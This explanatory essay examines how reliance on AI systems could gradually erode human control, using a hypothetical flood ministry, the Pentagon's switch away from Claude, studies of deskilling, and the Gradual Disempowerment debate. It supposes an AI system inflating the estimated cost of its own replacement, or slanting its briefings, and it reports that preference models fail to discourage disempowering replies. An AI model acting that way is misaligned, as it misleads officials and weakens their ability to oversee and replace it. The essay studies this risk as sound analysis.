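Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that users had actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when there were signs that users had taken an action or made a value judgment that was not really their own, as one would expect if they had come to regret it. Ratings are therefore useful for detecting harm only when users notice it, and can be misleading otherwise.

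Developers can use such ratings in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each prompt and picked the one the preference model scored highest. If the preference model had penalised disempowering replies, choosing from more candidates should have made them rarer, but the rate barely changed. The preference model didn't reward such replies as strongly as the raw user ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage them either. The program that judged the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

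What people approve of depends partly on how they are asked. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users compared a model's original answers with those of a retrained version. They preferred the original answers when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery, they chose the retrained version's answers more often, though not by a clear majority. Similarly, a ministry might get different answers if it asked officials whether they liked a briefing than if it asked whether the briefing had helped them judge the project.

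### Whether growing reliance is justified

The less worrying explanation for these findings is that people rely on AI more because its advice is good enough to justify it. Students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues answered only 49 per cent of the questions correctly on their own, so those with a reliable assistant were right to follow it. Similarly, an official would waste public money by double-checking every cost estimate from a system that was almost never wrong.

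The overall share of advice that people follow does not show whether their judgment is improving or deteriorating. Suppose 90 per cent of a system's recommendations are good, and officials at first accept 60 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones, or 57 per cent overall. Three years later, they might accept 80 per cent of the good recommendations and 20 per cent of the bad, which would raise overall reliance to 74 per cent. If they instead accepted 80 per cent of the good and 60 per cent of the bad, it would rise to 78 per cent. The two increases are similar, even though officials would be accepting a smaller share of bad advice in the first case and twice the original share in the second.

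To tell justified reliance from habit, a ministry needs some recommendations whose quality it knows. It could ask engineers to investigate a random sample of files in full, then check whether officials had accepted the good recommendations more often than the bad ones. It could also watch what happens after an update makes the system worse at some task. Officials with good reasons for relying on the system should soon rely on it less for that task, while those acting out of habit would continue until someone pointed out the errors.

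Researchers would also need to follow people for much longer and include a comparison group that works without AI, which the month-long fake news study lacked. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues for tracking effects that grow or first become visible as people keep using AI, including lost skills and gradual changes in what they believe. Interviews could show things that transcripts leave out, such as whether someone who sent an AI-written letter still agrees with it a year later.

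The existing studies fit a mixture of the two explanations. Reliance rose modestly in several of them, sometimes with an adviser accurate enough to justify it. But the students without feedback trusted a consistently wrong assistant as much as a consistently right one, so the assistant's accuracy cannot explain their trust. A ministry therefore has little reason to assume that officials' growing reliance reflects the quality of the briefings if those officials rarely learn how their decisions turned out.

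## Dependence on computing infrastructure and the cost of withdrawing

If the ministry discovers that its briefings are slanted, it can switch the system off the same day, but it may not be able to work without the system for much more than a day.

OpenAI has published figures on how fast it can shut down its own models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company adopted a rule in August 2026 that it will halt any internal process that causes a security alert unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But these are research jobs, and stopping one mostly delays an experiment. If the ministry stopped its briefing system, it would still have thousands of documents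 on every barrier and no staff free to read them.

### What leaving costs

The *exit cost* is what a user or institution would lose by dropping or replacing a system. For the ministry, it would include new contracts, security checks, retraining and the backlog that builds up in the meantime.

Suppose, using invented figures, that leaving costs $50 million and the ministry could otherwise earn, or avoid paying, 10 per cent a year on that money. Leaving then costs the equivalent of $5 million a year, so a rational ministry will keep the system if its faults cost less than that each year. In general, if leaving costs S and the annual rate is r, the ministry will tolerate a loss of up to rS a year. For the same reason, the supplier could charge up to $5 million a year more than an equally good rival without losing the contract.

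The formula assumes that the benefit of leaving lasts indefinitely, which is doubtful when AI companies overtake one another every few months. If a rival's advantage would last only five years, the ministry would tolerate a loss of about $13.2 million a year, because five annual savings of that size are worth $50 million today. The ministry would also tolerate a larger loss if it expected leaving to become cheaper. If it thinks the exit cost will fall to $40 million next year, it can rationally accept a loss of up to $15 million this year and wait.

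The ministry must also notice the loss. If it spends $1 billion a year on construction, $5 million is half a per cent of that budget, and officials could easily miss it among ordinary cost overruns. If they think there is only a 20 per cent chance that the loss is real, they would need to suspect a loss of $25 million a year before leaving made financial sense.

### Chips, data centres and cloud services

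The ministry has least control over the chips. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that run AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Google designs its own AI chips, which gives Nvidia some competition, but TSMC makes those too. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so the ministry cannot replace these suppliers and can only choose whose chips to rent.

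A government ministry usually rents its AI systems, along with storage and other software, from a cloud company that owns the data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 per cent of the $143 billion that organisations worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). To change provider, the ministry would have to move its files, rewrite any software that uses the old provider's databases and login systems, and repeat its security checks.

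The cloud market is concentrated, but its leaders' shares still change. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter, when Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower. This doesn't prove that customers can leave easily, because the market grew by 43 per cent in the year to the second quarter, and Google could gain share just by attracting more of the new spending. Anthropic also entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time, so some customers could come to depend on one company for both the model and the computers that run it.

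Many people learn they depend on a cloud company only when it fails. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services at more than a thousand companies, including the messaging app Signal, the AI search engine Perplexity and several British banks. Two automated processes had interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database that many services used. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but the knock-on failures lasted most of the day.

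A month later, a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Someone who kept one as a backup for the other might have lost both, even though they are run by rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

These outages caused much inconvenience, but they ended within a day. An institution can often get through a day by postponing its work, so the outages are weak evidence of whether it could manage for the months that a permanent replacement might take.

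### The model and the ministry's records

The developer controls how a model behaves, even when someone else runs it. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome. Still, the agency needed Anthropic's help and would have had to find another model without it.

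Installing another model can be quick. In *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, a software company that hosts AI models on secure military networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was "simple". The surrounding work is slower, because staff have to disconnect the old model from each piece of software in turn, and the new one must pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system "takes months and months and months".

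The ministry legally owns its documents, but it may not control everything the system has stored about them. Over three years, officials might have corrected hundreds of briefings and told the system which contractors tend to underestimate costs. Those corrections may sit on the supplier's servers in a form that no other system can use. Switching to a new model may also mean rebuilding the search index, because many systems store each document as a list of numbers that only one model can interpret. Before it signs the contract, the ministry should therefore find out what it would be able to export.

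Moving everything has a drawback too, because an omission in an old briefing could then outlast the system that wrote it.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The best-documented replacement of an AI supplier began with a dispute over contract terms. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that it was the first frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the government's classified networks. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

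On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month period for transferring its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

The military could not stop using Claude at once. Within a week of the order, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) described reports that the military was using Claude in operations against Iran. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

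Finding another supplier took much less time than making the switch. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of the month, which would mean the switch took about seven months. Months earlier, the department had moved Palantir's Maven Smart System, which military staff use in planning strikes.

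Unclassified work also faced delays. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for such work on 31 August, after months of security testing.

In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael had gone further in September, claiming that many Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Both men have reasons to call the move a success, since Michael led the negotiations against Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven. Nobody has published an independent comparison of the work before and after the switch.

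One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to features the government's platform lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the complaint is not clear evidence that the new models were worse.

A flood ministry might find it harder to leave its supplier than the Pentagon did, because it has less money and no presidential order to speed up the move. Its supplier also might not offer to help with the move, as Anthropic repeatedly did. But leaving might be easier because few of the ministry's files are classified.

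The case also leaves out the hardest part of the ministry's problem, which is noticing that something is wrong. The Pentagon left because of restrictions it could read in a contract. According to the court, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance. A ministry with subtly slanted briefings might also be pleased with its system, and would then have no reason to start the seven months.

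The parties are still in court, though not over whether the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case, and 17 former officials have asked the court to reconsider.

### What staff can still do unaided

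If the ministry wanted to stop using AI altogether, it would need people who could write briefings without it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that governments can lose that option because their use of AI succeeds. The system saves money, so the ministry employs fewer experts, and each year it becomes harder to take the work back, even if the system performs badly. Training a replacement for a retired flood engineer could take a decade, far longer than replacing a model.

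The most discussed evidence that skills fade comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The clinics continued to do some examinations without AI. In these unaided examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

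These were experienced doctors, and three months is a short time in which to lose a skill. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed in the clinics. Critics noted that the clinics did far more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been more hurried. The results with AI also fit that explanation. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the earlier unaided rate. If doctors had only become less skilled at working alone, we would expect the AI-assisted rate to be at least as high as the earlier one. Differences between the patients in the two periods could also explain part of the gap.

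People may also never acquire the skill, a related problem for which a randomised experiment provides stronger evidence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 per cent for those without one, and were not significantly faster. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but this comparison was not randomised because they chose how to use it.

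The experiment was small and covered a single session, so it can't show whether the engineers would have caught up with practice. If the effect persists, the ministry should worry more about an engineer hired after the system arrived, who may never have learned to assess barriers without it, than about one with 20 years of experience, who may only be rusty.

Staff also develop skills that apply to only one AI system. Scientific American explains that people who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check. With a new model, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's own. Kahn therefore worries that people could be slightly more likely to overtrust the AI in the first weeks after a switch. Officials who leave a slanted system could briefly be easier for the next one to mislead.

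### Leaving one system and leaving AI

The Pentagon reduced its dependence on Anthropic but not on AI. It now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. At the same conference, one official told Vincent that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office.

Giving up AI would be far harder for the military than changing models was. According to Sankar, planning 1,000 strikes in one day once took 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four. Even if Sankar exaggerates the saving tenfold, planning at the same pace without AI would take about 100 times as many staff hours.

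Competition makes it easier to leave any one system, and prices are falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. But the price of the model may be a small part of the cost of leaving. If the model accounts for $5 million of the ministry's $50 million exit cost, a 13-fold price drop would save about $4.6 million but would not reduce the cost of security checks, new software and retraining.

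Open-weight models give users more protection. Their developers publish the trained model, so a ministry can keep a copy and run it on its own computers. The developer cannot then withdraw that copy, change it or raise its price. The Pentagon's new selection includes one such model, Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Sankar. The ministry would still need chips and people to maintain the system. An unchanged copy would also gradually become less capable than newer models, and it would keep any slant it had when the ministry downloaded it.

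None of this does much to reduce dependence on AI in general, and it could deepen that dependence. A ministry that can always find a cheap replacement for its AI system has less reason to keep engineers who can write a briefing by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may still have replacement options, effective decision rights and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If a ministry could choose among five AI systems but had no engineers left, its only replacement options would be other AI systems, which might have the same bias.

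Citizens seem to dislike arrangements they can't reverse. Wuttke and colleagues gave people in the UK descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that emphasised efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions emphasised a risk, such as dependence that would be hard to undo, both fell sharply. The experiment measured reactions to short texts, not how dependent any government is, but it suggests voters might support paying for a tested fallback.

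### The supplier's leverage and the system's own

A supplier gains leverage over an institution that can't easily leave. The Pentagon at first justified its action against Anthropic partly by claiming that the company could access its models after installing them on military systems. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The company could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its two remaining restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Anthropic's lawyer also told the appeals court the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission.

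Anthropic's leverage therefore came from the contract and from the military's wish to keep using Claude. The government had leverage too. Before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply the model without restrictions. A supplier with thousands of small customers and direct control of its servers would have much more leverage than Anthropic had with the Pentagon.

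This was a dispute between people, and nothing in the court's account suggests that Claude influenced it. An AI system could still benefit from a high exit cost even if its supplier does nothing. Cutting off the developer's access does not remove the values trained into a model. In the illustration, officials may leave in place any slant that costs the ministry less than $5 million a year, even after they discover it, whether or not the system has an aim of its own.

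The system would gain more direct influence if the ministry asked it to write the briefing on its own replacement, because the ministry would then rely on the system's estimate of the exit cost. If the briefing put that cost at $80 million instead of $50 million, the ministry would rationally tolerate a loss of $8 million a year instead of $5 million. Nobody has documented a case of this, and a bad estimate could just as easily come from ordinary error or a supplier's instructions.

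## From individual choices to institutions and governments

A ministry that builds a few unnecessary barriers each year still controls flood policy. People lose control at a higher level only if small shifts like this add up across thousands of officials and the institutions that normally correct one another fail to do so. Shifts add up when they point the same way, and one widely used AI system can influence many officials in the same direction at once.

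### Why a shared tilt adds up

If an AI system's slant raises the chance that officials approve a close decision from 50 to 52 per cent, it adds 20 approvals in 1,000 such decisions. The total would typically vary by about 16 through chance alone (one standard deviation, or √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5)), so an extra 20 would look unremarkable. In 100,000 decisions, the slant adds 2,000 approvals, while chance variation is only about 158. The slant's effect grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

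Human advisers have biases too, though not all in the same direction. Suppose each adviser prepares 100 files and leans two percentage points towards approval or rejection, with equal probability. Each adviser then adds or removes two approvals. Among 1,000 advisers, most of these shifts cancel, and the net change is typically about 2 × √1,000, or 63 approvals.

| Decisions | Approvals added by one system's two-point tilt | Typical chance variation | Typical net effect of separate two-point leans |
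|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 158 | 63 |

If each adviser leaned by ten points instead of two, the typical net effect would still be only about 316 of 100,000 decisions. A government could therefore replace 1,000 advisers with one system that was one-fifth as biased, get a fairer briefing on every file, and still skew its overall policy more.

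Real advisers are less independent than this. They attend the same engineering schools, read the same journals and want to please the same minister. If they all lean one percentage point towards building, that adds 1,000 approvals in 100,000. A fair test would therefore compare the system's bias with the bias that human advisers share, which nobody has measured for a ministry. A single system's bias is also easier to correct once someone finds it, because one update can remove it everywhere, whereas retraining 1,000 advisers would take years.

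The example also assumes that the decisions are close. A slight slant changes fewer outcomes when most projects are obviously good or bad. A sycophantic system's errors would also partly cancel out, much as human errors do.

### Finding the tilt

An auditor who knew that officials should have approved exactly half of 100,000 projects would notice 2,000 extra approvals immediately, because they amount to more than 12 standard deviations. In practice, nobody knows the right share, and approvals also rise after a bad flood or a generous budget, so the auditor needs comparable decisions that the system has not influenced.

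The set of unaided decisions has to be large. With 1,000 of them, the auditor could estimate the normal approval rate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is nearly as big as the tilt. With 10,000, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points, and a two-point tilt would be easy to detect. Adding more AI-assisted decisions would not help much, because the number of unaided ones limits the precision.

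Uninfluenced decisions also become harder to find as the system spreads. If the auditor compares the ministry with a neighbour that uses the same system, the comparison won't show the tilt. If the system was involved in half of the neighbour's decisions, the auditor would measure one point of tilt instead of two. Decisions from before the system arrived are free of its influence, but they were made in years with different budgets and weather. Engineers could judge a sample of files by hand, but they may have learned about soil from the same system's summaries.

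Even a clean comparison would not show whether the extra barriers were mistakes, so the auditor would also need to find out how well the projects performed.

### Governments that already rely on AI summaries and drafts

AI already mediates between citizens and officials in some areas, including public consultations. In May 2025, the British government announced that Consult, a tool built by its own AI team, had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The government reported that the results were nearly identical to those of officials. Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. They can't have read every response, because that would have left less than two seconds for each.

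A tool's agreement with officials on the main themes is a good sign, but one unusual response can also decide the outcome of a consultation. If the hydrologist's letter were one of 2,000, a tool could identify every common theme correctly and still miss it. Tired staff with 50,000 responses to read might miss such a letter too, though.

In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, had its staff and an AI model, Meta's Llama 2, each summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers scored the summaries without being told which were which. The human summaries received 81 per cent of the available points and the AI summaries 47 per cent. Reviewers said the AI missed nuance and context, and sometimes left out relevant material or focused on minor points. The test covered only five submissions and the model is now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current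 systems, but any ministry could repeat the test with a newer model.

Some lawmakers have also used AI to write laws. In 2023, the 36-member city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The other members learned only afterwards that a colleague had asked ChatGPT to write it, but they could at least read the whole text before voting. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan for AI to help draft laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. One system could then influence every step of the control loop, from how the government sees a problem to how it judges its solution.

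Political leaders also consult chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and Le Chat for a second opinion, which drew criticism at home. Military planners may have even less time for checking. If one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, as Palantir's technology chief claims, that person has about 14 seconds for each.

These cases show that the arrangement in the flood ministry is no longer hypothetical, though none shows an AI system pushing a government's decisions in a consistent direction.

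### Why societies have served people

Voters, courts and newspapers could still correct a consistent tilt across many ministries. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that AI could weaken those corrections too. Their hypothesis does not require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated grab for power.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why the economy, culture and the state, which they call "societal systems", have served people fairly well. People steer these systems explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. But the systems have also needed human labour and thought to function, so those who ran them had reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues call this dependence an implicit source of alignment, because it keeps the systems' results close to what people want without anyone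 having to demand it. They suggest its importance is hard to see because people have never had to live without it.

A state that depends on taxes from wages, for example, needs citizens who can work and are willing to pay. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to make sure citizens had a say. They might keep the vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring them.

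This result can come about without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies and governments that keep people in roles AI can fill more cheaply will lose out to rivals that use AI. They also argue that AI systems could follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, if a media company already earns more from outrage than from accuracy, an AI system that is better at raising revenue will produce more outrage.

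Effects in one area then spread to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which may bring friendlier laws and further profits. Voters might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but the same companies would be putting pressure on the state and the culture those voters rely on. On this account, people might eventually have too few resources even to support themselves. Giving each AI system the aims its designer intended would not prevent any of this.

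Two cases challenge the historical premise. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour, but this gave the slaves very little influence. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have produced appalling results while still depending on people, but argue that this dependence eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Most pensioners, by contrast, do no paid work, yet many democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Explicit control can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while they live alongside many people whose labour is still needed.

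### AI between citizens and the state

Gradual disempowerment and steering through information can happen separately. A country could automate most of its jobs and still give voters accurate information, or keep everyone employed while a single briefing system shaped what its ministries built. But if people became less necessary as workers and taxpayers, they would have to rely more on explicit forms of control, such as voting and protest, which they can't use effectively on issues they don't know about.

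Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI advice. They also expect AI to act as an intermediary in culture, where the concern is that it would write, select and translate much of the material people use to work out what they want. Experiments on political persuasion only partly support this concern, since X's algorithmic feed shifted some views but a chatbot's hidden arguments barely did.

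To resist a decision, people have to learn that something is wrong, find others who agree and get the message to someone with authority. Each of these steps can pass through an AI system. Say 100 residents know that the ground under the planned barrier is sinking, and each uses an AI tool to write an objection. If they use many different tools that each omit the point one time in ten, about 90 letters will include it. If they all use one tool that omits it as irrelevant, it will be missing from every letter unless the resident notices and puts it back. The ministry could then summarise the letters accurately and still not learn that the ground is sinking.

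The same technology can also help people be heard. Someone who struggles with official language can use it to write a clear objection in minutes, and a ministry that once read only a sample of its 50,000 responses can process them all. Whether citizens gain or lose influence overall will depend on how much each tool leaves out and whether the tools leave out the same things.

### Whether people would push back

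Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't simply notice the process and stop it, because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, which makes coordination harder just when people need it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this picture of society far too passive. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that large technological changes provoke. People also respond to what they believe a technology is doing, whether or not they are right, much as a false rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. Jedlička therefore expects AI's progress to branch, stall or reverse in places. The "social singularity" of the title is a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, possibly before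 such AI exists.

The hypothesis has become part of what people believe about AI. In October 2026, it reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. A process that depends on going unnoticed becomes less likely each time someone describes it in public, though decades of public awareness have not stopped climate change.

Jedlička's claim that Kulveit and colleagues consider no opposing feedback is slightly too strong. They discuss using state power and cultural attitudes to protect people's economic position, but expect companies' growing influence to weaken these defences. The disagreement is about how strong the resistance would be, which neither side has measured. Jedlička also describes the historical analogies as mainly heuristic, so they show that societies can redirect a technology but not that societies will do so in time.

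People also have to notice a loss before they can resist it. Workers replaced by machines know what they have lost and whom to blame, but people harmed by a briefing that omits a letter won't know this until the barrier fails, and perhaps not even then. Jedlička's objection is therefore strong against the economic part of the hypothesis but weaker against the part about steering through information.

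### The pace of institutional change

Another objection concerns speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving fast. But they think it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower. Ministries have procurement rules, unions, security reviews and staff who like the old way of working. These give courts, legislators and journalists time to find problems and respond.

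Slow adoption makes a sudden, unnoticed loss of control less plausible, but it is less reassuring about gradual erosion. A ministry might take 15 years to hand over its briefings to an AI system, and by then most of the engineers who remember the old method could have retired. The ministry needs to learn of its mistakes before it loses the ability to correct them, and mistakes about flood barriers also take a long time to discover.

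Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A briefing on a flood barrier involves both kinds of task. If the system gets the cost estimates right, officials may come to trust it equally on which objections deserve a paragraph. A careful ministry would treat the two differently, which is the sort of institutional adaptation Kapoor and colleagues have in mind. Their position is more a call for action than a reassurance, since they want institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

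The Pentagon replaced Claude within months even though switching was difficult, which suggests that a huge bureaucracy can still drop an AI system it relies on. But it was responding to an open dispute rather than to a gradual loss of control, and it moved to other AI systems.

### Whether rival systems would check one another

If ministries bought from several suppliers, the systems' different tilts could cancel out, as human biases do. If two systems each handle half of 100,000 close decisions, and one tilts two percentage points towards approval and the other two points against, the extra approvals and rejections balance. If the first system handles 80 per cent of the decisions, there are 1,200 net extra approvals. If the decisions are split evenly but both systems tilt towards approval, one by two points and the other by one, there are 1,500.

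Park's tests of commercial models found large differences in how they responded to business pressure, which is some reason to expect their slants to differ. But suppliers have similar reasons to please their customers. Competition would discourage a slant that officials dislike, such as one that makes their work harder, but might encourage one they enjoy, such as a reassuring tone about projects they already favour. Several systems can also make the same mistake, as AI analysts often did when they voted on a misleading feed.

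Kulveit and colleagues respond similarly to the broader hope that the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check. These systems can correct each other because each influences the others, but the same influence can also spread a problem. For example, a free press can expose a ministry's bad briefings, but it does so less reliably if its reporters research the story with the same AI system that wrote the briefings.

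### A hypothesis without a threshold

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They give no figure for how much influence people must lose before the loss becomes hard to reverse, and they acknowledge that people lack an external reference point for measuring it. Someone whose expectations have shrunk along with their influence may report feeling as much in control as ever.

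Critics can fairly object that this makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, because its defenders can treat protests against AI as a sign that the process is still at an early stage, and a lack of protests as a sign that people haven't noticed it. Defenders can reply that there is no agreed threshold for the loss of press freedom either, yet researchers usefully track whether press freedom is rising or falling.

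Researchers would have good reason to doubt the hypothesis if governments relied heavily on AI for a decade and still changed course after elections as readily as before. If policy became less responsive to voters in countries that adopted AI early than in other countries, that would be a reason to worry, though researchers would have to rule out many other causes. Until someone makes these comparisons, the hypothesis is a coherent account of how human control could erode, but there is no basis for saying how far the process has gone in any country.

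### How experts rate the loss of human agency

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. One risk was "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control, to the point where people may feel disempowered or lose the ability to think well for themselves.

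The panel did not rate loss of agency among the five most severe risks, which included dangerous capabilities, concentration of power, and false or misleading information. It was also not among the five risks that experts most often named as a top concern. But even with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Only five other risks stayed above 10 per cent with these measures, so the figure for loss of agency lies between roughly 5 and 10 per cent.

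A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. A 5 per cent chance of one within five years is alarming, but the estimate may be too high. Specialists in a danger tend to give higher estimates than forecasters with proven records, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also let experts rate only the risks they knew about, which may have raised the figures further.

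Other features of the survey could have lowered this rating. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophe caused by a cyberattack than one caused by slow social change. Most of a 20-year process would also fall outside a five-year window. The closely related risk of overreliance ranked twentieth for severity but eighth as a top concern, perhaps because the severity scale misses some of what worries people about it.

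Individual comments were more relevant to the ministry's problem. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from lost agency at 10 per cent without new safeguards and 5 per cent with them, arguing that cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another feared that society would come to depend so heavily on networks of AI agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

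MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that its panel thought governments and the developers of general-purpose AI bore the most responsibility for managing these risks, while users and the public were the most exposed. In practice these groups overlap, because officials use AI too. If a government regulates AI companies using briefings written by those companies' systems, its source of information has a conflict of interest, even if every briefing is honest.

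### The argument among AI leaders

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should (*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, 2026). It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about entrusting life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

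Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story. All three companies compete for the same customers, so their leaders had commercial as well as principled reasons to appear to support human control.

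Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction works well for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can see whether the car has reached it. Writing a briefing on a flood barrier is also a task, and the official who reads it still makes the decision. But the briefing helps determine which options the official considers, and the official may not learn for decades whether the decision was good. If one system writes most of a government's briefings, it could have a large share in governing even though it only completes tasks.

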